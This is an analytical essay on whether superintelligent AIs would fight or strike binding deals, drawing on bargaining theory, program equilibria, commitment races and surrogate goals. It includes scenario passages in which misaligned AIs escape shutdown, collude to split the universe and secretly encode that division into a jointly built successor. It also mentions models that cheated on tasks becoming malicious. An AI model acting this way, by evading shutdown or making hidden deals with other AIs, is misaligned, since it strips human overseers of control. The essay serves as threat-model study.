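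AIs might also learn spite from people. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, but a desire to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. People often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence, and an AI that imitated them could do the same. Training might also fail to correct excessive punishments. If fear of a terrible punishment makes every AI in training cooperate, none of them ever has to carry it out and learn that it is too harsh.

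Developers already have reasons to use competitive training. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes language models that improved their general reasoning by playing zero-sum games against copies of themselves. The experiments measured reasoning and do not show that the models became spiteful. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing such games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and selecting AIs by their absolute scores. They are not confident that this would work on an AI whose training had already gone wrong in other ways.

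*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) tested eight language models for something close to spite. Each model chose how many points it and another model would receive. In one version, the options were (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6), with the model's own points listed first. A model that cared only about its own points would choose the first option. In the formula above, the second becomes best when s exceeds 1/6, the third when it exceeds 2/3 and the fourth when it exceeds 3/4. Some models gave up points to reduce their peer's advantage, while others maximised their own, and most denied being envious when asked directly. The points had no use outside the game, and the instructions told models whether they were ahead or behind, which probably encouraged them to compete.

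Affonso's experiments also suggest that a model's intelligence does not determine how it treats others. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, changed unpredictably between versions, and could not be inferred from ability tests. A model that refuses to cooperate isn't necessarily spiteful, since refusing often benefits it. But if this variability persists, two equally capable superintelligences could have very different attitudes to conflict.

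An AI might also become spiteful even if its training never rewarded spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats a model's character as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in its training data, so reinforcing one can bring out others. For example, models that learned to cheat on their tasks have sometimes become malicious more generally.

### Wars that benefit a faction

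An AI might also start a war that is bad for it as a whole. Powell models this by dropping the assumption that each side decides as a single agent. One side consists of two factions, and the faction in power decides whether to fight. It must give the other faction a share λ of whatever their side holds, enough to prevent a revolt but less than half. It keeps power with probability r if there is peace and r′ if its side fights and wins. If its side loses, both factions get nothing.

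In peace, the ruling faction can expect to receive this fraction of its side's holdings:

K = r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ

If p is the divided side's chance of winning and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, no settlement suits both the ruling faction and the opponent when

p(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ) > dK

Suppose p is 0.5, d is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, and that victory would raise the ruling faction's chance of keeping power from 0.5 to 0.9. War is worth 0.45 to the faction's side and 0.33 to the faction itself. The opponent would concede up to 0.55 to avoid war, but the faction could expect only half of that, about 0.28, so it fights. The other faction on its side would gain by promising it 0.33 in return for peace, because that would leave the other faction with 0.22 instead of the 0.12 it expects from war. But if the other faction came to power, it would have no reason to keep the promise. This commitment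 problem is between two factions on the same side, and no agreement between the two opponents removes it.

This motive is much stronger when war would destroy little of the prize. If war would destroy only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it, as a year's delay would, the ruling faction in this example would fight for an increase of less than one in a billion in its chance of keeping power.

### Whether an AI's copies could form factions

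A superintelligence would probably run as a very large number of copies, some of which might manage weapons while others ran factories or did research. If the copies managing weapons received more computing power during a war and kept it afterwards, they would resemble Powell's ruling faction.

Copies of an AI would have a motive for war with each other only if they cared which copies were in charge. Copies that all want the same thing for the world have no reason to care, because any of them would use the power in the same way. Copies that each want to keep running, or to succeed at their own task, could become rivals. Copies might also come to differ as they learned from different experiences, or as the AI modified some of them and not others. *The Pando Problem* points out that developers can already train one underlying model to produce several distinct characters, so it isn't obvious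 what counts as one AI.

There is some evidence of unity among current models. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) discusses security incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated readily with similar agents, and some appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. It leaves open whether they valued the other agents or just found it easy to work with agents that shared their goals. Only copies that valued one another or shared a lasting goal would probably stay united once their interests diverged.

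Models sometimes cooperate even when they are not copies of each other. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whether the partner was a copy or another large model. But when the partner was a small model that defected, the larger model ended up defecting too. A few aggressive copies might similarly spoil cooperation among the rest.

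Even a label can divide agents that share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents had to agree on a leader or on a member to remove. When the experimenters told them which model family each belonged to, they split along family lines, although nothing rewarded them for it. If superintelligences behaved similarly, this could keep each AI's copies united but make them more hostile to an AI from a rival developer.

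A superintelligence can also prevent splits in ways that no government can. It can inspect its copies completely, restore them to a common version and delete any that disobey. This requires regular contact, which would be hardest to maintain with the hidden, scattered copies that protect an AI against a first strike. Copies that had been cut off for months might have changed too much to accept the others' authority, and might go on fighting after the rest had made peace.

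## Binding agreements and jointly built successors

The strongest argument that superintelligences would not fight starts from the idea that an AI able to rewrite its copies to keep them loyal could also rewrite itself to keep a promise. A government that signs a treaty cannot stop itself or a later government from wanting to break it, but an AI could remove its own ability to break a deal and let its rival check the new code. An AI that was growing stronger could then guarantee that it would not use its later strength to demand more. Both sides could give up the option of striking first. If a prize could not be divided, they could draw lots for it, and the loser would hand it over. If they also pooled their evidence, they would agree on who would probably win a war, and could divide a divisible prize accordingly without destroying any of it.

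This is close to what Dafoe called the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, and its best theoretical support comes from economics. In *A commitment folk theorem*, a paper about games in general rather than AI, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) wrote that "the potential of voluntary conditional commitments is essentially unlimited". AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is more guarded in the commentary on its fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026): "Positive-sum cooperation is often possible, but requires credible commitments."

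### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

Tennenholtz applied it to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The earlier example of a first-strike advantage is such a game. Peace gives A 0.6 of the prize and B 0.4, but each does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 0.5 and 0.3.

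Now suppose both submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise attacks. Both programs then keep the peace. If either side submits anything else, the other's program attacks, so A would get at most 0.5 instead of 0.6 by switching, and B at most 0.3 instead of 0.4. Neither gains by switching, even though they play only once and nobody can punish a cheat afterwards.

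Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes in any such game, but each player must get at least what it could secure against an opponent trying only to hurt it. In this example the minimums are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so peace can hold with any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7. This is the entire original bargaining range, none of which was stable while each side could profit from a surprise attack.

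### What conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to agreements that need a shared lottery. In one example, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. When the players choose independently, they do best on equal terms if each fights with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of 3.125. If a coin toss decides which of them relinquishes, each gets 5 on average.

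The players don't need an outsider to toss the coin. Each submits a binding device of the kind that DiGiovanni and Clifton later used, containing the odds the player wants and a number between 0 and 1 that the player picked at random. The devices add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, one player relinquishes, and otherwise the other does. The result is random as long as either number is, so neither player can rig it. If the odds in the two devices differ, both players fight.

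The theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of actions. Each game has a set of devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum. Committing is voluntary, because each player can still choose to play the original game. Two AIs could use such devices to draw lots for supreme control, since the loser's own device would carry out the result.

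Conditional promises can easily contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment device respond to the other's text rather than to the action it produces.

They leave open whether devices like theirs could exist outside mathematics, and who would supply them. They also point out that a game may have a great many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't select one. For example, a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts have a deal only if they sign the same one. They are fairly likely to do so if they talk beforehand, unless each is already bound to a different contract.

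### Recognising a willing partner

Two AIs from rival developers would not run identical code, so Tennenholtz's program would attack even a sincere partner. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call his equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so opponents that act alike get the same treatment.

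Another approach is for a program to look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof below a certain length. When two DupocBots meet, each seems to need a proof about the other's search for a proof, and so on without end. The logician Martin Löb resolved this problem by showing that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. With a high enough length limit, both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate.

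What an agent does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that DupocBot always defects against CupodBot, while CupodBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff. Similarly, an AI that kept the peace unless it could prove its rival would attack could itself be attacked by a more suspicious AI.

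These programs are only a few lines long. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls it "hopeless in practice" to prove how an ordinary program will behave if an opponent wrote it to be misleading. In a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Superintelligences should be much better at such proofs. In about two months, language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. But it would also be far harder to prove anything about a superintelligence.

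A may not need to be certain that B's program will match A's choice. In the first-strike example, suppose A assigns probability q to B's program matching A's choice and 1 − q to it attacking whatever A does. Keeping the peace gives A 0.6 if B matches and 0.3 if B attacks, so it is worth 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q). Attacking is worth 0.5 in either case, so A should keep the peace if q is more than two thirds. The same threshold applies to B. If a surprise attack left its victim with nothing, the threshold would rise to five sixths.

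Duclaux and colleagues found similar thresholds in simulations with eight programs that received only partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs needed to be 80% sure of a partner before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and the kind of information they received.

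A more serious obstacle, shown by a theorem in the same work, is that reading programs achieves nothing if each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. The players are then back in the original game, and in the first-strike example both would attack. Testing a rival's behaviour does not solve this if the rival can tell when it is being tested. Binding agreements therefore also depend on solving the earlier problem of proving that a copy is genuine.

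### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand each other's programs. In one test, models read 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names didn't indicate how they behaved, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Much stronger models have since come out and would presumably do better.

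In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that received the opponent's code while they ran. After each match, the copies could study each other's programs and rewrite their own. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceivers exploited the cooperative copies only moderately and did not do much better than their opponents overall. In a simulation where successful types became more common, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the copies that simply maximised their score took over.

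The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and later relied more on how their opponents had behaved. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could punish betrayal without reading any code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a war that happens only once.

Glass replaced programs with strategies in plain English. One player reads the other's strategy and then either shares a sum of money equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which choice each of nine strategies implied against each of the others. Strategies that shared only with cooperative partners did best. Always sharing and always keeping the money were each outdone by another strategy that did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

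Two of the nine strategies show how well-intentioned conditions for sharing can conflict. One did not share with any player it judged too generous to exploiters. The second did not share with any player that would take from an unconditionally generous one. Both shared with some of the other cooperative strategies, but they took everything from each other.

In both studies, the submitted program or text determined what the player did. A player could write a misleading program but could not display one program and run another. The experiments therefore suggest that current models can make some use of transparency when they have it. They did not test whether two hostile superintelligences could obtain it.

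### A successor that both sides build

The two AIs could jointly build a new AI to carry out their agreement and give it control of their resources, instead of proving what their own code will do. Each side could watch every step of the successor's construction, so neither would have to wonder whether the other had handed over an altered copy of its own code.

In the earlier example, a leader with a three-week lead expects the laggard to catch up. A war that destroys 20% of the prize is worth 0.71 to the leader and 0.09 to the laggard. A successor that permanently gave the leader 0.81 and the laggard 0.19 would give each 0.1 more than it expects from war. The laggard could not demand more later, because by then it would have no chips, factories or weapons of its own. In Powell's terms, the successor reduces Δ to zero.

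The handover can also be gradual. If the leader contributes eight data centres for every one from the laggard, and strength depends on data centres, the ratio of their strengths stays at 8 to 1. Once they have handed over half of everything, the successor is as strong as both of them together and can start to enforce the deal.

All this depends on the successor doing what both sides expect. Let q be the probability, in each side's view, that the successor will fail to deliver its share, perhaps because the rival has hidden a flaw in it. The leader prefers a share x to war if (1 − q)x is greater than p(1 − d), where p is its chance of winning. The laggard prefers its share if (1 − q)(1 − x) is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding the two conditions gives

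q < d

so the AIs can agree on a successor only if the risk that it fails is smaller than the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war carried a 5% chance of mutual ruin, each could accept nearly a 5% risk. If war only caused a year's delay in settling the galaxies, they would have to be sure to within one part in 5 billion.

Building a trustworthy successor may be difficult even without a rival. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 wants its successor to share its goals. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, but its goals are a set of conflicting rules of thumb, and it doesn't know which of them it endorses. It puts off most of these questions and builds a successor with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. A joint successor could have a simpler task, since it only has to divide the resources and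 protect each side's share. It wouldn't need to understand what either AI wanted its share for. But the laggard knows that the leader has had weeks longer to learn how to hide a flaw in the successor.

Control of the hardware is a separate problem. A successor running in the leader's data centres would last only until the leader switched it off or altered the machines. To avoid this, the successor would need chips that both sides had inspected from manufacture onwards, and enough of them to defeat either side. Two superintelligences might write the software within hours, but building and replacing chips would take much longer.

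Meanwhile, power could keep shifting. Suppose the leader has stopped growing and the laggard, starting at an eighth of its capability, doubles every week. If the successor takes too long to complete, the leader does better to attack at once. By Powell's condition, this is the longest they can take:

| Share of the prize that war would destroy (d) | Longest time the leader can wait |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15 days |
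| 0.10 | 8 days |
| 0.05 | 4.5 days |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ (one year's delay) | 0.002 seconds |

Temporarily halting the laggard's growth would extend these deadlines, but the leader would need to be able to verify the halt.

### Two fictional settlements

AI Futures Project describes two deals between AIs in its 2026 scenario. In the first, the most capable American AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and decides to work with the copy. They mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs throughout the Chinese company's systems, in something like a corporate merger. Neither AI can seize power alone, and without each other both would probably end up powerless relative to the United States, so the partnership holds without readable promises. Two superintelligences with no stronger opponent wouldn't have this reason to stay together.

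The American government then shuts down Agent-4, but the AI has already escaped, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. Deep-1, now improved and renamed Deep-2, gains control of much of China's military technology. In late November 2027 the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at 10%. They have the motive of a declining side, because they expect to lose their edge soon to the United States, which has more chips and is rapidly improving its own AI, Elara-3, which is loyal to its makers. They try to provoke a war between human states, and when the United States responds with restraint, they offer Elara-3 a deal. Under its terms, Elara-3 can do as it likes with the Earth, Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

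Misaligned AIs with a 10% chance of winning would not normally get 75% of the prize. In the risk-neutral model, Elara-3's side concedes at most 0.10 + c, where c is the value it puts on avoiding war, as a fraction of the prize. It would therefore concede 0.75 only if c were at least 0.65. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, Elara-3's side could expect 0.9(1 − d) from fighting and would accept 0.25 only if d were at least 0.72. Both figures assume that the misaligned AIs get everything that peace saves. If the two sides split the savings equally, c would have to be at least 1.3, which is more than the whole prize.

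The scenario's author acknowledges that the misaligned AIs ask for more than their strength would justify, and gives two main reasons why they get it. First, Elara-3 minds the death and destruction a war would cause, which could make c very large. Second, Elara-3 is averse to risk, like the people it represents. It would rather have 25% of space for certain than a 90% chance of all of it if a quarter is worth at least 90% as much to it as the whole. This is plausible for people, who may find 5 billion galaxies almost as good as 20 billion. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are less afraid of destruction, partly because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing. The 90% may also include wars that nobody really wins.

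A weak AI could not count on any of this against a misaligned rival. If the rival cared nothing for human lives, was neutral about risk and expected to lose only 5% of the prize in a war, it would concede at most 15%.

The three AIs then design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty between governments and, secretly, the division of space. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, which requires new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. They also cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new AI. Tamper-resistant monitoring devices later replace these measures, and by the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips.

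The shutdown is meant to stop power from shifting while the chips are in production, but it leaves a large gap. Intelligence agencies can only hope that undeclared computing power stays below 5% of the world total, which could be half as much as the declared chips still running provide. If an AI had 5% of the world's computing power hidden away and doubled its capability every week while everyone else stood still, it would match the other 95% in a little over four weeks. The AIs are also not entirely confident that they have built the deal into Consensus-1's goals, and they can accept some doubt only because the alternative is so destructive.

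The peaceful outcome is not evidence that superintelligences would settle, because the author considers it just as plausible that the deal collapses into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, finds the events a little too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything.

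*AI 2027* starts from different assumptions. A single company dominates the American race, and in one of the two endings Agent-4 lets its developer shut it down without a fight, which Kokotajlo now considers a flaw. The later scenario ends much like that one, with an AI, Consensus-1, that enforces a settlement. But its author took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the resemblance does not make the outcome more likely. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both.

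*AI 2027* also includes a failed attempt at an agreement, before the scenario splits into its two endings. In August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's computing power and China has 10%. China approaches the United States about a treaty but gets nowhere, because American officials would rather extend their lead. A leading superintelligence might likewise delay a binding agreement in the hope of better terms later, unless its rival could attack in the meantime.

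## Clashing demands made in advance

The ability to make binding promises can cause a war. If each AI binds itself to a demand before it learns what the other has demanded, the two demands may add up to more than the prize, and neither AI can then back down. This can happen even if both know exactly how likely each is to win a war and what each would lose by fighting.

### Bargaining by letter

Schelling described a buyer and a seller who each know the worst price the other would accept. The first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or reject it. If they bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer once signed, both may sign before the other's letter arrives. Their prices then conflict and there is no sale, although both wanted one.

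In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain some unintended wars this way. In the 1750s the French and British governments sent expeditions to the Ohio valley and built forts there to claim it. Neither wanted a war, but their forces clashed and neither side found it possible to retreat. On this view, an earlier agreement not to stake claims would have been unrealistic, because staking claims is part of how rivals bargain.

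In a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, each side decides whether to try to bind itself to a demand, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one side succeeds, the other can still give way, but if both succeed, there is a war. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen later showed that when an attempt has a small cost, both sides try, and each demands the most that an unbound rival would accept, so the chance of war is q².

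An AI that could rewrite its own code might almost always succeed in binding itself to a demand (a q close to 1), which would make this kind of war more likely. In Baliga and Sjöström's version of the model, suppose war would cost each of two equal sides 0.1 of the prize. If q is 0.9, both sides try to bind themselves whenever an attempt costs less than 0.009 of the prize, and war follows 81% of the time. If q is 0.99, war follows 98% of the time, but only if an attempt costs less than about 0.001 of the prize.

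A more destructive war can also be more likely in this model. An unbound side will concede more to avoid it, so trying to bind itself to a demand becomes more profitable for the other side. Suppose q is 0.5 and each side has a secret cost of trying to bind itself, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2 of the prize. If war costs each side 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.1, the chance of war rises from 1.2% to 7.4%.

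### Demanding half or 70%

Suppose two AIs are equally strong and war would cost each of them 30% of the prize's value, so war is worth 20% to each. Each can either bind itself to demand 70%, or ask for 50% and stay free to accept less. An AI that asks for 50% will accept 30% from a rival that has bound itself, because war is worth only 20% to it.

| | B asks for 50% | B demands 70% |
|---|---|---|
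| A asks for 50% | Each gets 0.5 | A gets 0.3, B gets 0.7 |
| A demands 70% | A gets 0.7, B gets 0.3 | War, worth 0.2 to each |

There are two peaceful equilibria, in which one AI demands 70% and the other gives way, but each AI prefers a different one. In the mixed equilibrium, each demands 70% with the probability r that makes its rival indifferent between the two choices:

0.2r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.3r + 0.5(1 − r)

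This gives r = 2/3. Both AIs demand 70%, and so go to war, with probability 4/9. Each gets 37% of the prize on average, although they could have split it equally.

More generally, if each AI might demand an amount g above half and would lose an amount c in a war, the chance of war is (g/c)², as long as g is no greater than c. A larger prize need not change the chance of war. Suppose war would only delay expansion by a year, so the AIs would lose about three galaxies in total, or one and a half each. If each might demand one galaxy more than half, the chance of war is again 44%.

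The AIs might not play this equilibrium. Each does best to demand 70% whenever it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to do the same. If both think so, both will demand 70%, and war is certain.

Conditional commitments would let the AIs toss a coin over who gets the 70%, giving each an expected 0.5. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that a player who expects its rival to give way gains nothing from such a deal. A player might also pretend to expect this to get better terms.

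### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) why an AI might bind itself very early. An AI that chooses its actions purely by their expected consequences will threaten a rival that seems likely to give in, and will give in to a threat that it believes. If two such AIs face each other, each wants to bind itself before learning what the other has done. An AI that waits could work out a better demand, but it might also discover its rival's commitment and give in to it.

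Which AI comes first in this race depends on how much each knew when it chose, not on which acted earlier. If the leader binds itself to a demand on Monday and the laggard binds itself on Friday without having heard about it, the leader's demand has no influence on the laggard's.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish bullying but disagree about what counts as bullying. One might use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose war would leave both with nothing, A's utility equals its share of the prize, and B's utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A 66.7% of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B 38.2%. If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai–Smorodinsky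 share, their demands add up to 104.9% of the prize, and the resulting war leaves both with nothing.

A lead of a few weeks could help the leader win the race to commit first. With a three-week lead and a war that destroys 20% of the prize, the leader prefers any share above 0.71 to war, and the laggard would concede up to 0.91 rather than fight. If the leader bound itself to demand just under 0.91 before its rival could make commitments, it could get nearly all of the 20% that peace saves. It would also have time to make its commitment easy to check.

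But the leader would have to choose this figure without knowing how strong the laggard would become. If the laggard turned out to be half as capable as the leader instead of an eighth, war would be worth 0.27 to it, and it would refuse the 0.09 on offer. The leader could avoid this by making its demand depend on the laggard's strength, but it would need a reliable way to measure it.

The laggard may also be committed already, perhaps because its developer trained it to refuse unequal deals. Being able to predict this would put the leader at a disadvantage. If it foresaw that the laggard would refuse anything below 0.25, it would do better to concede 0.25 than to fight. A laggard too weak to predict the leader would have no such reason to concede.

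Checking commitments also takes time. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% and only afterwards discover that the other has done the same. If the laggard needed a month to verify the leader's commitment, a three-week lead might not prevent this clash.

### Whether a wise AI could ignore such demands

Some people reply that an AI is tempted to join a commitment race only if its rivals give in. A wise AI would refuse to reward a rival for binding itself, so the rival would have no reason to do it. The wise AI would not have to fight every time. In the example above, it could accept a demand for 70% just under 60% of the time. Its rival would then get slightly less than 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 on average, which is no better than asking for half.

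This policy deters a rival only if the rival knows about it before choosing a demand. Some rivals may commit to a demand without first checking the other AI's policy, perhaps because they expect most AIs to give in. Against such a rival, an AI following this policy goes to war about 40% of the time and gets 0.26 on average, less than the 0.3 it would get by giving in.

Two wise AIs may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks its own fair share is 55%, and A demands that much. B thinks A deserves only 45%, so it accepts just often enough to hold A's average payoff to 0.45, which is about 71% of the time. When the disagreement is small, this policy is less likely to lead to war than two rigid demands, but it still does so 29% of the time.

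*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that superintelligences don't need to hurry. Each could refuse to look at the other's commitment until it had carefully chosen its own. If their demands then overlapped slightly, they could punish each other in proportion instead of going to war. Each would destroy enough of its rival's share to reduce it to what its own demand left over, plus another half point for every point by which its own final share fell short of its demand. Under this rule, two AIs that each demanded 51% would end up with 47% each. Losses grow quickly with the overlap, and two demands for 60% would leave each AI with only 20%.

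The post's author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. An AI would gain by making an exception for rivals that bound themselves without knowing about the exception, since giving way to them would not encourage others to bind themselves. But if AIs made this exception, rivals that bound themselves blindly would win again. The author still thinks that proportional punishment might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

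### Making a clash harmless

Other proposals leave the demands unchanged and reduce the damage when they clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such a change a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every side at least as well off as before, however the sides would have bargained. The sides do not have to agree on what division is fair or how likely a clash is.

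In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. If both claim the desert with an army, they fight and each loses 5. If only one claims it, that country gains 2 and the other gains nothing. If neither does, each gains 1. The countries could instead tell their representatives to make claims without armies, but to treat a clash of claims as if each country still lost 5, perhaps by tying the representatives' pay to that imagined loss. The representatives would have the same incentives as before, so they should make the same claims. But each country would gain 1 from a clash without armies. In the mixed equilibrium, each representative claims the desert one time in six, so both claim it one time in 36. The change prevents a war in those cases and raises each country's average gain from 0.83 to 1.

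Each country must make its instructions conditional on matching instructions from the other, or it might face an army without having one of its own. The representatives must also really act as if a harmless clash were terrible. The argument assumes, too, that they will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure.

Two AIs could replace war with a binding lottery with the same odds. DiGiovanni suggests they could also simulate the war and honour the result. If the AIs in the 50% or 70% example left the bargaining to delegates that still treated a clash as worth 0.2, the delegates would clash 44% of the time, as before. But each AI's average share would rise from 0.37 to 0.5, because a clash would no longer destroy anything.

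If the AIs themselves chose their demands knowing that a clash was harmless, both would always demand 70%, which would be dangerous if one of them then refused the draw. An AI might therefore accept a draw only if its rival would make the same demand whether or not the AI accepted. A stricter condition is that the rival must demand no more than it would have if it had known there would be no draw. A rival that demanded 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% without the hope of a draw, would meet the first condition and fail the second. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition AIs would require.

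Some conflicts have no safe Pareto improvement unless the sides have further options, such as payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which each player loses 9 in a clash. Payments make possible a substitute game in which each loses only 2 on average in a clash. When the substitute game ends in a clash, the players carry out the original clash 5 times in 12 and otherwise both back down. War becomes rarer but does not disappear, because the other payoffs must keep the same proportions for the players to bargain as before. In randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common. Bets with an outsider would allow such improvements in nearly every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed, but two superintelligences might have no outsider to bet with.

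These methods need firm commitments, though not always ones that a rival can read in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments the sides can verify afterwards. Such commitments would help only if an AI that broke one still had something to lose.

### Fallback rounds

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds a second round of bargaining into the AIs' programs. Each program contains a normal demand and a proposed fallback. When two programs meet, they first check whether their normal demands would clash. If so, they compare fallbacks. If the fallbacks match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise, the original demands stand and the AIs go to war.

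The AIs might then disagree about the fallback, as they did about the prize. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome in the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI has no reason to avoid a program that protects it from doing worse than its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for one AI without being worse for the other. In the 50% or 70% example, each AI's least favourite efficient outcome gives it 30%, so a clash would leave each with at least 0.3 instead of 0.2. Each AI might refuse to let its rival count on more than 0.3 after a clash, because the rival would then have less reason to give way.

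This guarantee is much weaker if the AIs can demand anything up to the whole prize. An AI's least favourite efficient outcome is then getting nothing, and in most of the earlier examples both sides would prefer war to that. The guarantee would rule out only wars that were worse for at least one AI than total surrender.

Fallback rounds also require each AI to verify what its rival would have demanded from an opponent without a fallback. Otherwise, the rival might secretly demand more because a clash had become less damaging. Each AI must also believe that its rival won't punish it for offering a fallback. DiGiovanni now thinks the published program needs changes because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so rivals could exploit it.

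### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann first described them publicly in 2017. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an AI should add a meaningless goal to its existing ones so that any threats will target the new goal.

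Suppose the laggard is likely to threaten the leader's factories. The leader could build a successor that minds the destruction of a worthless asteroid slightly more than that of its factories. The laggard would then gain more by threatening the asteroid. The successor would concede about as much to save the asteroid as the leader would have conceded to save its factories, but if bargaining failed, the laggard would destroy only the asteroid.

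Only the leader has to change its goals, but the laggard must be able to verify the change and to carry out the new threat. The leader loses bargaining power if the new threat is cheaper to carry out than the old one. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this with the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out a threat would cost the victim T and the threatener C, and α measures how credible the threat is, the victim pays

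α(T − C)/2

If the threatener loses less by carrying out the new threat, the victim gives up more. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a surrogate goal is hard to design because the two sides may not know exactly how attractive the new threat is compared with the old one.

A surrogate goal also works only against threats. If the laggard wants the leader's factories for itself, destroying an asteroid will not satisfy it.

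### When the AIs would adopt these remedies

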